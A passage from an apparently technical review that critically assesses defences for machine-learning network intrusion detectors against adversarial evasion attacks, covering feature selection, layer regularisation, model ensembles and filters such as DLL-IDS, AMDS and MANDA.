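The 2026 draft claims that its recommended small network outperforms adversarial training. elShehaby and Matrawy compared it with adversarially trained networks that had four or five hidden layers and used all the features. At ε = 0.5, attacks on the small network succeeded less than 30% of the time on average. Average success was above 50% and 60% against the deep ReLU networks and approached 100% against deep tanh and ELU networks.

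The small network resisted these attacks better than the large networks did, but this doesn't show that reducing a network's size works better than adversarial training, because the networks also differed in depth and features. The draft doesn't include results for an adversarially trained network with one hidden layer and 30 features. If adversarial training lowered the small network's attack success from 30% to 10%, the best advice would be to use both methods.

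The image results suggest that the combination is worth trying. In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, adversarial training on enlarged images gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness at every size. If flow detectors behave similarly, adversarial training that is done well should remove much of the disadvantage of having more inputs. It did not do so in the draft, which may be because flow data is different or because the training was weak.

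The draft doesn't specify which attack, budget or number of steps the adversarial training used. This omission is serious because a network trained at ε = 0.1 could easily fail at 0.5. The draft also gives no training times for the adversarially trained networks, so its claim about computational savings is based on how much computation adversarial training generally takes and on the training times for ordinary networks.

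The figure of less than 30% is an average, and an attacker would use whichever attack works best. If the average covers all three attacks, it could be below 30% even if PGD and BIM each succeeded 39% of the time, as long as FGSM succeeded only 10% of the time.

### Is ReLU robust or only hard to attack?

elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking. A ReLU unit that receives a negative sum outputs zero, and its derivative is also zero, so the attack's calculation gets no information through it. They present this as a natural protection. But if they are right about the cause, the adversarial examples still exist, and a better attack could find them.

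Their explanation may be only partly right, because an inactive ReLU unit is insensitive to small changes. Its zero derivative misleads the attacker only if a larger change would activate it. Suppose a hidden unit has the weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a bias of −0.5, like the three-feature detector, and receives the flow (0.2, 0.2, 0). Its sum is −0.3, so it outputs zero. Changing each feature by 0.4 in the right direction would raise the sum to 1.1 and activate the unit. If the next layer gives this unit a negative weight, activating it would help malicious traffic pass, but FGSM would miss this because the unit's derivative is zero at the starting point.

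In the draft, iterative attacks generally succeeded more often than single-step FGSM, and success rose with the budget. Both results are evidence against complete gradient masking, because useless gradients would have given PGD and BIM little information to guide their steps. Partial masking remains possible, since an attack can improve with more steps and still miss many adversarial examples.

The draft includes no gradient-free attack, which would have been the obvious check. elShehaby and Matrawy could also have run an easier check, because they had already trained tanh and ELU networks with the same layouts and features. They could have built adversarial examples on those networks, tested the ReLU networks on them and compared the results with the direct attacks.

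The draft's confidence measurements are hard to reconcile with its attack success rates. It defines the drop in confidence as the fall in the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The deepest networks showed a very small drop, and the draft concludes that attacks made them confidently wrong. But by this definition, a network that went from confidently right to confidently wrong would show a drop of nearly 100 percentage points. Perhaps the experiment measured confidence in whichever class the network chose, or perhaps most flows in the sample never changed class. Without knowing which, one can't use these measurements to explain why deep networks fail.

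The lack of domain constraints also affects the results on the number of features. Some of the 123 columns record categories such as the destination's region, and an attack with ε = 0.5 can give them values that match no region, producing a flow that an intruder can't send. Part of the larger networks' extra vulnerability may therefore come from changes that are impossible in practice, and removing features might help less against an attack restricted to valid changes. The experiments also cover only plain fully connected networks, so they provide little evidence about architectures designed for tables, such as TabNet.

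### Choosing features that an attacker can't easily change

A defender can instead remove the features that attackers find easiest to manipulate. elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*, rate each feature from 0 (very hard to change without breaking the traffic or the intrusion) to 1 (easy). The score is the geometric mean of five components:

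PS = (PS₁ × PS₂ × PS₃ × PS₄ × PS₅)^(1/5)

- PS₁ is 0 if the feature identifies a protocol, an address, a port or something else essential to the connection, and 1 otherwise.
- PS₂ depends on how many values the feature can take. It rises from 0.5 for two values to 1 for 255 or more, and is 0 if the feature never varies.
- PS₃ is 0.5 + 0.5/2^c, where c is the number of other features that are highly correlated with this one.
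- PS₄ is 0 if the attacker has no access to the feature, which is often the case for traffic coming back from the server. It is 0.5 if the attacker can influence the feature through several others, and 1 if the attacker can change it directly or through one closely correlated feature.
- PS₅ is 0.5 if changing the feature means altering the whole flow, as with an average, and 1 otherwise.

A feature with any component at zero scores zero and is classed as low. Scores of at least 0.87 count as high, because that is roughly the score of a feature with one component at 0.5 and the rest at 1. In UNSW-NB15, 25 of the 47 features are low, 4 medium and 18 high. In the repaired CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 38 of the 88 features are low, 19 medium and 31 high.

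The score can understate how easy some features are to change. Suppose the mean size of the packets an intruder sends is highly correlated with two other features. Then PS₃ is 0.625 and PS₅ is 0.5. If the other components are 1, the score is about 0.79, which is medium. But the intruder can raise the mean packet size by padding every packet. Correlation hinders an intruder who wants to move two related features in opposite directions, but not one who is happy for both to rise.

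Researchers can also disagree about what an attacker controls. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* lists 42 of 82 flow features as controllable, mostly the timing and size of packets the client sends, and excludes TCP flag counts. elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed published attacks on real traffic and listed flag counts among the features they might affect, because some attacks insert dummy packets with chosen flags. A defender who uses the first list to choose inputs might keep features that an intruder can change.

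Removing features by score had almost no effect on clean performance. A neural network's F1 score went from 0.9557 with all features to 0.9544 with only the low class on UNSW-NB15, and from 0.9997 to 0.9998 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. For detectors already in service, elShehaby and Matrawy also tried replacing the medium and high features with their training averages, without retraining. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, recall stayed at 99.99%, but precision fell from 99.97% to 96.84%, so about 3% of alarms were false. Masking the features during training as well avoided this loss of precision.

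These clean scores may somewhat overstate how well the detector works. Its remaining inputs include the destination's region, derived from its address, and the application, derived from the port number. In a dataset recorded on a test network, such details can reveal which machines the researchers chose to attack. elShehaby and Matrawy avoided raw addresses for this reason, but the detector could still use the region as a shortcut. Testing the same detector on another network would show how much it relies on that shortcut.

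The protection this method offers depends on which inputs it removes, not just how many. Suppose a linear detector gives all 88 CSE-CIC-IDS2018 features a weight of 0.1, and an attacker can change the 50 medium and high ones. With ε = 0.1, the attack moves the logit by 0.50. Removing the 31 high features leaves 19 that the attacker can change and reduces the shift to 0.19. Removing 31 low features instead makes the detector just as small, but the attack still moves the logit by 0.50.

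Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues found a similar pattern on images in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023). They restricted PGD to a random selection of each image's inputs. When the change to each input was capped at ε, the attack's success depended on ε multiplied by the share of inputs it could change. An attack on half the inputs with ε = 0.2 therefore did about as well as one on all of them with ε = 0.1. Success fell substantially only when the share dropped below about 10%. In the example above, removing only the high features leaves a third of the inputs changeable, so the image results favour removing the medium class too. elShehaby and Matrawy also prefer this option, because it didn't reduce clean performance. The comparison with images is approximate, since the features an intruder can change are not a random selection.

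One adversarial test used an attack that adds a few random bytes to packets without any knowledge of the detector. The altered packets remained valid traffic, which makes this test more realistic than those in the two depth studies. Another test used an attack on features that respected domain constraints. The defence reportedly made the detectors significantly less vulnerable.

However, the padding attack was not adapted to the defence. It mostly changes packet sizes and byte counts, and the defence removes many of these features, so the attack was almost certain to fail. elShehaby and Matrawy assume that the attacker doesn't know which features the detector uses. An attacker who did know would try to influence the remaining ones, for example by sending requests that make the server reply differently.

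Attackers may still be able to change a feature that scores zero. The service a flow uses scores zero, but Sheatsley and colleagues' attack on NSL-KDD changed it more often than any other feature. If an intrusion works equally well over another service, zero is the wrong score for that intrusion. A single score can't reflect such differences between attacks, so defenders would do better to rate features separately for floods, password guessing and other types of attack.

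### Treating layers differently

Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026) keep the whole network and try to stabilise its weakest layers. Their paper, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, has the same main title as Heydari and Nyarko's and builds on the same kind of adversarial training. Their method, LARAR, is mainly a training defence, but it also attaches a small extra classifier to each hidden layer.

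The method starts from a limit on how much a disturbance can grow. In a ReLU network, each layer can multiply the size of a change in its input by at most the largest factor by which its weights can stretch any input. If that factor is 1.5 in each of five layers, a disturbance can grow to as much as 7.6 times its original size. If it is 0.9, the disturbance shrinks to at most 0.59 times its original size. Extra layers therefore increase sensitivity only if they amplify changes, which may be why depth made no difference in the theory for untrained networks but did in the flow experiments.

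LARAR measures each layer's vulnerability by attacking a batch of flows and dividing the change in the layer's output by the size of its original output. It multiplies each score by a weight that the network learns, then adds the results to the training loss. Nasir and colleagues tested it on UNSW-NB15, using a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and an attack budget of 0.3. The table gives accuracy.

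| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Transferred examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.23% | 12.47% | 8.92% | 15.34% |
| Adversarial training | 94.88% | 27.00% | 28.70% | 38.29% |
| LARAR | 95.01% | 31.45% | 33.18% | 42.51% |

LARAR improved on adversarial training by four or five percentage points and took 18% longer to train, but white-box attacks still defeated it about two times in three. The PGD test has the same weakness as Heydari and Nyarko's, because ten steps of 0.01 are too few for a budget of 0.3. This probably explains why FGSM did more damage than PGD to both defended networks. The study did not check whether the altered flows were valid traffic, and it left adaptive attacks to future work.

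The learned weights are also a problem. Lowering the weight on a positive vulnerability score always lowers the loss, so training pushes the weights down. They started at 1 and ended at −19.3 and −19.1. Once a weight is negative, the term rewards vulnerability instead of penalising it.

The final values seem to depend mostly on how long training lasted. The optimiser, Adam, rescales its updates, so a weight that always moves in the same direction changes by roughly the learning rate at each step. Training on 65,865 flows in batches of 64 for 20 passes took about 20,600 steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, such a weight would fall from 1 to about −19.6, whatever the layer's vulnerability. By the same calculation, both weights turned negative around the end of the first pass.

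Vulnerability nevertheless fell during training, by about 20% in the first layer and 34% in the second. Other parts of the loss could explain this, including a direct penalty on changes in the last hidden layer. Nasir and colleagues credit the adaptive weights with the largest gain in their tests of individual components, from 28.70% to 30.87%. A two-point difference could easily be due to chance unless it recurs over several training runs. Testing a version with the weights fixed at 1 would check the explanation directly.

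## Do several models resist better than one?

A defender can run several models and combine their predictions. An alteration built to fool one model may not fool the others, so the system can still raise an alarm. How much this helps depends mostly on how often the models fail on the same flows.

### What a vote can gain

Suppose an attacker alters a batch of malicious flows, and each of three models misses 10% of them. Under a majority vote, a flow evades the system if at least two models miss it. If the models fail independently, the share that gets through is

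3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. If the same flows fool all three models, it is still 10%.

Most real ensembles lie between these cases. Let s be the chance that a flow which fools one model also fools another. If we assume for simplicity that a flow which has fooled one model fools each of the other two independently, the share of flows that evade the vote is 0.1 × (3s − 2s²).

| Chance that a flow which fools one model fools another | Share that evades the vote |
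|---|---|
| 10% (independent failures) | 2.8% |
| 25% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 75% | 11.3% |
| 100% | 10.0% |

By this calculation, the vote has no advantage once half of the adversarial examples transfer. Sheatsley and colleagues found that at least 93% transferred on NSL-KDD in the best cases for the attacker.

Majority voting can also make detection worse. If three independent models each miss 60% of the altered flows, the vote misses 64.8%. White-box attacks often succeed more than half the time, so a vote among models that are each weak against such an attack may do worse than any one of them.

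A stricter rule raises an alarm whenever any model does. If the models' errors were independent, only 0.1% of the altered flows would get through, but false alarms would be more common. Three such models that each flag 2% of benign traffic would together flag 5.9% of it, compared with about 0.1% under a majority vote.

Weighted fusion combines the models' probabilities and gives some models more influence. If three models rate a flow 45%, 45% and 90% likely to be malicious, a majority vote labels it benign, but even with equal weights the average is 60%, which raises an alarm. The weights usually reflect how well each model did in earlier tests, so they may be wrong for a new attack.

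Haroon and Ali instead test candidate algorithms on adversarial examples and add the robust ones to the ensemble. This should lower each member's miss rate, but it could also favour models that resemble each other, which would raise s.

Combining models doesn't help when they give the same answers, whichever fusion rule is used. *TAD* (2022) compared majority voting, averaging probabilities and Dempster–Shafer combination, a rule for merging uncertain evidence. All three did about as well as a single model. The models' only task was to flag adversarial examples, and each used the same network with one more layer than the model before it, so it isn't surprising that they mostly agreed.

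### Attacking the combined output

An attacker who knows about the ensemble can attack its combined output instead of relying on transfer.

Suppose a defender pairs the three-feature detector, whose weights are (2, −1, 0.5), with another that has weights (2, 1, 0.5) and a bias of −0.1. Both give the example flow a logit of 1.1, and FGSM with ε = 0.4 lowers either logit to −0.3. If the system averages the two logits, the opposite weights on packet size cancel. An attack with the same ε can lower the average by only 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0, so the system still catches the flow. Evading the averaged system takes an ε of 0.44, compared with 0.31 for either detector alone.

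So an ensemble can help even against an attacker who targets all of it, provided the models disagree about which changes make a flow look benign. If the weights in the example had the same signs, evasion would still take only 0.31. But a single detector with weights (2, 0, 0.5) and a bias of −0.3 would do exactly as well as the pair, because the gain in this case comes from ignoring packet size.

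He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining weak defences produces a strong one. They attacked three combined defences for image classifiers, with full knowledge of each, and measured the average Euclidean distance between the original and altered images.

| Combined defence and dataset | Distance needed without the defence | Distance needed with it |
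|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| Ensemble of specialists, MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three adversarial-example detectors, CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Feature squeezing runs one classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the outputs differ too much. The attack fooled it on every image tested. On MNIST, the altered images had to be 23% further from the originals to fool the combination than to fool colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the distance was smaller for the combination, probably more because the two experiments ran the search differently than because of the defence itself. The classifier's outputs also differed less on the altered CIFAR-10 images than on ordinary ones, with average scores of 0.168 and 0.225.

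Abbasi and Gagné proposed an ensemble of specialists, with one classifier for all ten digits and 20 others that each handle a subset. They expected that an attacker couldn't fool all of them at once. Warren He and colleagues added up the attack objectives of every classifier that could recognise the chosen wrong digit, and minimised the total. The ensemble unanimously misclassified every image altered this way.

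They also measured how often adversarial examples transferred between the three detectors. Examples built against Gong's and Metzen's detectors fooled Feinman's 96% and 92% of the time, so Feinman's detector added little to the other two. Examples built against Feinman's detector fooled the other two only 21% and 18% of the time, so a single transfer rate, like those above, doesn't show how much transfer depends on direction.

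He and colleagues conclude that combining weak defences doesn't make a strong one, partly because the altered images still look normal to a person. That standard doesn't apply to flow records. The attack needed an 81% larger change against the specialists than against one classifier, and an intruder might not be able to change the traffic that much and keep a flood working. Their result is still a serious objection to any ensemble whose designers attacked only one member, because the attack that succeeded targeted the whole ensemble.

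*ATHENA* (2020) is more optimistic. It trains each classifier on a differently transformed copy of the data and combines their outputs, for instance by majority vote. It argues that two or three transformations rarely cover every kind of attack, but that a larger and more varied set can. Having many classifiers is not enough by itself, since the ensemble of specialists had 21.

### Splitting the features between models

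Giving models different inputs is one way to make them fail differently. Jiang, Lin and Kang (2022) proposed this for Internet-of-Things networks in *FGMD* (Feature Grouping and Multi-model Fusion Detector). According to *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025), FGMD trains several classifiers with different architectures, each on its own subset of the features. For example, a defender might give timing features to one model, packet features to another and connection-state features to a third. An attack that alters only packet sizes would then change the input to just one of the three models.

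When the models read different features, the security of the vote depends on which features the attacker can change. Suppose three models read packet rate, mean packet size and duration separately, and the flood from the earlier example has to keep its packet rate. The attacker can't fool the packet-rate model, but can fool the other two and win the vote. The defender could give the packet-rate model more than half of the total weight, but then the other models can't change the result. This has the same effect as removing the features that an attacker can easily change, which a defender can do with a single network.

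Splitting features among models also hurts performance on ordinary traffic, because no model gets all of a flow's features. A high packet rate might be suspicious only in a long flow, and a model given rates but not durations can't learn that. The feature groups also aren't fully separate in problem space. Delaying packets raises the duration and lowers the packet rate, so one change to the traffic can alter the inputs of two models.

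FGMD assumes a black-box attacker. Its threat model excludes an attacker who knows the feature groups and the fusion rule, so it doesn't answer the objection by He and colleagues. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) splits the features further, across 13 models that each use one feature and are weighted by reliability, but it uses them only to flag adversarial traffic.

### Classifying in layers

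A layered system classifies traffic into broad categories first and narrower ones later. One model might separate benign traffic from floods and password guessing, and another, trained only on floods, would identify the type of flood.

McCarthy, Ghadafi and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks using Hierarchical Learning*, first attacked an ordinary classifier that distinguishes several kinds of traffic. They changed only one feature, with a perturbation size of 0.02, so that the intrusion would still work, and 90.25% of the attacks evaded the classifier. They report that a hierarchical model withstood the crafted attacks and was about as accurate as the original on unaltered traffic.

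Their explanation is that the hierarchy leaves an attacker less to exploit without breaking the intrusion. This is plausible because a model with a narrower task may rely on fewer features. The hierarchy might also limit the damage when one kind of intrusion is mistaken for another, which McCarthy and colleagues say could benefit the attacker. For instance, if the top model recognises a flood, the operator still gets an alarm even if a lower model misclassifies it.

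In a hierarchy, unlike a vote, an attacker has to fool only the top model if no other model examines the flows it labels benign. If the top model misses 10% of altered flows, that 10% gets through, however many models lie below it. The decisive test is therefore an attack built directly on the top model, since examples built on an ordinary classifier might fail only because they transfer badly.

### Pairing a deep network with a classical model

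Yuan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Framework to Enhance the Adversarial Robustness*, combine a neural network with an older kind of machine learning, on the grounds that adversarial examples built on one transfer poorly to the other. Their system, DLL-IDS, works in three steps:

1. The deep network classifies the flow and passes the values from its hidden layers to a filter.
2. The filter estimates from those values whether the flow is adversarial.
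3. If the filter flags the flow, a classical model classifies it again and its answer is final. Otherwise the network's answer stands.

The classical model is label spreading, which connects each flow to its neighbours in the training data and gives it the most common label among them, counting closer neighbours more heavily. A small change to a flow shifts these distances only slightly, so most of the same neighbours still determine its label.

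Yuan and colleagues tested four attacks on NSL-KDD, all generated using a network with five hidden layers. The attacks altered 35 features and left the other six, including protocol and service, unchanged. In the comparison of the network with DLL-IDS, the perturbations stayed within 10%. DeepFool, one of the four attacks, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The table gives accuracy.

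| Attack | Deep network alone | Label spreading alone | DLL-IDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 94.3% | 91.8% |
| FGSM | 75.7% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| BIM | 67.3% | 82.5% | 86.2% |
| DeepFool | 32.3% | 74.7% | 72.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.9% | 77.8% | 71.7% |

DLL-IDS clearly beat the deep network under attack. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with a different kind of network, it raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 17.1% to 63.7%. On NSL-KDD, however, label spreading alone did about as well as the whole system. The label spreading figures come from a separate test, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign that combining the models helped. Label spreading may have done well mainly because the attacks did not target it.

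Classical models vary in how well they resist attack. The same Carlini–Wagner examples reduced the accuracy of logistic regression from 92.5% to 30.0%, and that of a support vector machine (a classifier that separates classes by the widest margin) from 89.4% to 38.9%. The accuracy of naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent evidence, fell only from 87.2% to 83.1%. The choice of partner therefore matters a lot, and the best one might be different on another dataset.

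DLL-IDS also raised many false alarms, which its accuracy figures alone don't show. Under DeepFool, it had a recall of 98.4% and a precision of 69.8%. Together with its accuracy, these imply that it flagged roughly 70% of the altered benign flows. Yuan and colleagues designed DLL-IDS partly to stop attackers from flooding operators with false alarms, so this is a weakness by their own standard.

An attacker who knows the design can either fool the network without triggering the filter, or trigger the filter on purpose and fool label spreading. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a carefully built attack had defeated this type of filter on images. They think theirs is more resistant because the layers of their network are closer to linear. Their attacks targeted the network without the filter or label spreading, so they didn't test that explanation.

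### Changing which model answers

Some attackers use a detector's responses to train a generator to produce traffic that the detector accepts. *Apollon* (Paya, Arroni and colleagues, 2024) is designed to prevent this by varying the classifier. Its candidates include logistic regression, random forests and a transformer, and it can also use groups of them.

Apollon chooses among its options using Thompson sampling, which balances those that have worked well against those that are still uncertain. Each option has a probability distribution that describes how well it is likely to do. For every flow, Apollon draws a random number from each distribution, uses the option with the highest number, and updates that option's distribution according to the result. Paya and colleagues report that Apollon detected attacks successfully without losing performance on ordinary traffic.

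Picking a classifier at random leaves the average miss rate unchanged. If three classifiers each miss 10% of the altered flows, a system that picks one of them at random also misses 10%, whereas a majority vote misses 2.8% if their errors are independent. A flow that fools only one of the three gets through a third of the time when each is equally likely to be picked, and never under a majority vote. Random selection can still make the system harder to imitate, because it gives the attacker inconsistent answers.

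The protection is also limited in time, since Paya and colleagues claim only that attackers can't learn the system's behaviour within a realistic training period. Thompson sampling becomes more predictable as it gathers evidence, because it ends up choosing an option with a clearly better record nearly every time. It also needs feedback on whether each answer was right, which on a live network usually means somebody has to label the traffic. An attacker who builds examples on a substitute model, without querying Apollon, avoids the inconsistent answers.

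*Weiterentwicklung und Evaluation eines adversarial robusten Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025), a student thesis that extended Apollon, found that adding classifiers markedly improved resistance to black-box attacks on CIC-IDS2017. Changing the rule for choosing among them helped only occasionally. This slight evidence suggests that the variety of models matters more than the selection rule.

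### Using disagreement as a warning

A vote discards any disagreement between the models, but Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, use it as a sign of tampering. Their system has six models: a decision tree, a random forest, two kinds of boosted trees, logistic regression and a small neural network. It measures disagreement as the variance of the six models' probabilities for each class, averaged over the classes. The variance is zero if all six rate a flow 90% likely to be malicious, and 0.16 if three rate it 90% and the other three 10%.

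AMDS computes a suspicion score as a weighted sum of three signals: the disagreement between models, the uncertainty of the ensemble's overall prediction, and the flow's distance from typical benign traffic. If the distance is large, AMDS treats the attack as a shift in the traffic's statistics. Otherwise, it treats the attack as gradient-based. It then adjusts the weights of the signals and the models for that type of attack. A model's weight is proportional to the cube of its accuracy on that type, so a model with 90% accuracy counts about 3.4 times as much as one with 60%.

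To save computation, AMDS immediately accepts the vote's answer if the ensemble is more than 85% confident and disagreement is below 0.15. But with six models and seven classes, disagreement as the paper defines it can't exceed about 0.14. Unless the experiment rescaled disagreement first, that check never stopped any flows, and only the confidence check had any effect. An attack that fools most of the models would pass both checks.

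On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, AMDS helped most against two simple alterations that don't use gradients. When Olukola and Rahimi added random noise of 0.05 standard deviations to every feature, the plain vote was 54.5% accurate and AMDS was 83.8% accurate. When they added a constant 0.05 standard deviations instead, the figures were 49.1% and 55.2%. Four of the six models are built from decision trees, so a change that misleads those four can decide a plain vote, which may be why reweighting helped. However, AMDS had learned its weights from the same kinds of attack, and it lowered clean accuracy from 98.3% to 96.3%.

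Against gradient attacks, AMDS averaged 91.0%, slightly worse than the plain vote's 92.5%. On UNSW-NB15, across all the attacks, AMDS reached 52.7% and the plain vote 52.9%. Olukola and Rahimi attribute these low scores to the dataset's larger number of features, 190 instead of 77, which makes the same ε more damaging. But when they halved ε, the plain vote still reached only 51.5%, which casts doubt on that explanation.

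Olukola and Rahimi also attacked the complete AMDS system with two adaptive attacks designed to keep the flow misclassified while lowering its suspicion score. One searched in random directions, and the other started from an FGSM example and approximated the gradient. Testing the complete system makes AMDS the clearest attempt among these traffic designs to answer the objection by He and colleagues.

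| Attack | Accuracy, plain vote | Accuracy, AMDS | Flows that AMDS flagged as adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.1% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| PGD, cap on each feature | 95.5% | 93.4% | 1.8% |
| PGD, cap on Euclidean length | 83.4% | 80.5% | 14.0% |
| Adaptive, random search | 97.9% | 96.1% | 5.0% |
| Adaptive, approximate gradient | 95.8% | 94.4% | 3.1% |

The paper's main result is that the better adaptive attack succeeded 4.2% of the time. This matches the plain vote's error rate (100% − 95.8%), whereas AMDS was wrong 5.6% of the time. The plain vote did better in every row, so any resistance the system showed seems to come from having six models rather than from monitoring their disagreement. AMDS flagged very few of the altered flows, although its threshold was meant to flag 10% of clean traffic.

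Neither adaptive attack lowered the suspicion score. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that fooling the models conflicts with staying inconspicuous. But a weak search would produce the same result, and an attacker has little reason to lower the score when the system flags it only 3% of the time.

The two PGD rows are a further reason to suspect that the attacks were weak. Both used a budget of 0.02, but one capped the Euclidean length of the whole change and the other capped the change to each feature. A change no longer than 0.02 can't move any feature by more than 0.02, so the cap on each feature allows every change that the cap on length does, and many more. PGD with the cap on each feature should therefore do at least as much damage, but it did much less.

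Olukola and Rahimi caution that two adaptive attacks don't guarantee robustness. A stronger test would have to cope with the four tree-based models, which have no useful gradient. The tester could train neural networks to imitate them and attack all six models together, as He and colleagues did with the specialists, or run a gradient-free search with far more queries. The altered flows would also have to obey the domain constraints, which might favour the ensemble, since one valid change would have to mislead several different models at once.

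## Can altered traffic be caught or cleaned before it is classified?

A defender can put a component in front of the detector to catch altered flows or clean them. The first kind flags a flow as adversarial, and the system then blocks it or sends it for closer inspection. The second kind rebuilds the flow from patterns it learned in ordinary traffic, to try to remove the alteration, and passes the result to the detector. An operator can often add either kind to a detector already in service. But the defence fails if an attacker can fool both the component and the detector, which is how Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detection methods for images.

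### Catching flows that contradict their neighbours

*MANDA*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, looks for two signs that traffic has been altered. A malicious flow has to keep working, so it should still resemble other malicious flows after an attacker alters it. The altered flow will also lie just past the decision boundary if the attacker made the smallest change that works.

For the resemblance, it uses a method by Zhou and colleagues that gives similar labels to flows that lie close together. This is essentially the label spreading that DLL-IDS uses as its second classifier. Let p be the probabilities of "benign" and "malicious" from this cluster model, and q the same pair from the detector. The disagreement score is

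‖p‖ + ‖q‖ − ‖p + q‖

where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. The score is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they diverge. Suppose the cluster model rates the example flow 90% likely to be malicious both before and after the attack. The three-feature detector rates the original 75% likely to be malicious, which gives a score of 0.01. After the attack with ε = 0.4 it says 43%, and the score rises to 0.13.

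To measure closeness to the boundary, MANDA adds small Gaussian noise to the flow N times, runs the detector on each noisy copy, and computes

(1/N) Σ ‖qᵢ‖ − ‖(1/N) Σ qᵢ‖

If the noise doesn't change the detector's output, this score is zero. If the detector is 90% sure that half of the copies are malicious and 90% sure that the other half are benign, the score is 0.20.

A logistic regression model then combines the two scores into one decision. Wang and colleagues train it on clean flows and on adversarial flows they generate, so MANDA depends somewhat on known attacks. However, the model only has to learn how to weight the two scores.

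Wang and colleagues tested MANDA on floods and normal traffic from NSL-KDD, using a detector with one hidden layer of 50 units. The attacks did not change categories such as protocol and service, and they changed other features by at most 5% of their range. They are better described as feature-space attacks with some domain constraints, because NSL-KDD contains feature rows rather than packets, although Wang and colleagues call them problem-space attacks. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that each method caught while flagging 5% of clean flows. Artifact is the image-recognition method that NetDiffuser also targeted.

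| Attack | Cluster disagreement alone | Closeness to boundary alone | MANDA (both) | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.04% | 17.27% | 92.88% | 12.60% |
| BIM | 98.41% | 27.91% | 98.04% | 14.78% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.38% | 71.00% | 95.93% | 28.07% |

The paper's abstract reports a 98.41% detection rate for MANDA at this false-positive rate, and its introduction gives that figure for the Carlini–Wagner attack. In the detailed results, however, the figure is for cluster disagreement alone against BIM. Disagreement alone beat the combination against all three attacks, so the boundary score contributed nothing on this dataset at the 5% setting.

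Combining cluster disagreement with the boundary score was more useful on CIC-IDS2017, where the detector had to distinguish several kinds of intrusion. To catch 95% of the adversarial examples, MANDA had to flag 6.7% of clean flows under FGSM and 2.5% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 9.1% and 3.8% for cluster disagreement alone. The boundary score alone had to flag 83% under FGSM. Wang and colleagues think it did so poorly because MANDA adds the same amount of noise everywhere, although some classes lie much further apart than others.

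### MANDA's adaptive test

In the 2021 conference version of the paper, Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew nothing about MANDA. The journal version adds an attack they call adaptive. It pushes each altered flow past the decision boundary until the detector's probability for the wrong class exceeds that for the right one by 10, 20, 40 or 80 percentage points.

As expected, the boundary score got worse at recognising these flows, with its AUC falling from 0.932 at the smallest margin to 0.895 at the largest. MANDA's overall AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.980 because the attack also increases the disagreement score. If the detector's probability that the altered example flow is benign rises to 95% while the cluster model still gives a 90% probability that it is malicious, the disagreement score rises from 0.13 to 0.44.

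A proper adaptive attack would search for a flow that the detector and the cluster model both label benign, and that is far enough from the boundary to withstand the noise. Wang and colleagues argue that such a flow would no longer be an intrusion, because it would have taken on the properties of benign traffic. That may hold for some floods, but the cluster model only measures distances between rows of features, and packets can do harm even if their features look ordinary. The 5% limit on changes to each feature may have protected MANDA as much as its design did, since an attacker who can make larger changes has a better chance of reaching the benign cluster.

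The cluster model has no convenient gradient, but a tester could get around this by training a neural network to imitate it and attacking the imitation and the detector together, much as He and colleagues attacked all the members of an ensemble at once. Until someone does this, MANDA's results are good evidence that it works against attackers who don't know about it, but fairly weak evidence that it works against those who do.

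### What a 5% false-positive rate means on a network

The test sets for MANDA contained equal numbers of adversarial and clean flows. Real traffic looks nothing like that. Suppose a network carries one million flows a day, of which 100 are adversarial, and a filter catches 98% of adversarial flows while flagging 5% of the others. Each day it flags

0.98 × 100 = 98 adversarial flows
0.05 × 999,900 = 49,995 ordinary flows

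Only about one in 511 of the filter's flags is correct. On a test set with equal numbers of altered and unaltered flows, 95% of the same filter's flags would be correct, because altered flows would make up a larger share of the traffic.

For half of its flags to be correct at the same catch rate, the filter could flag only 98 ordinary flows a day, a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. The lowest false-positive rate in MANDA's published tables is 2.5%, so they don't show how many adversarial flows it would catch at 0.01%.

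The harm from false flags depends on what the system does with flagged flows. If it blocks them all, it disrupts about 50,000 legitimate connections a day, which few operators would tolerate. If it passes them to a slower classifier, as DLL-IDS does, the extra work may be acceptable, because that classifier processes only 5% of the traffic. Some false flags are also harmless. Wang and colleagues count an unaltered malicious flow as clean, and flagging one does no further harm if the detector has already raised an alarm about it. In most networks, though, the great majority of the 49,995 falsely flagged flows would be benign.

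The figure of 100 adversarial flows is an assumption, and an attacker could send far more. With 10,000 a day, about one flag in six would be correct. A filter like this is therefore better at detecting a large campaign than an intruder who sends only a few adversarial flows.

### Detectors trained to recognise attacks

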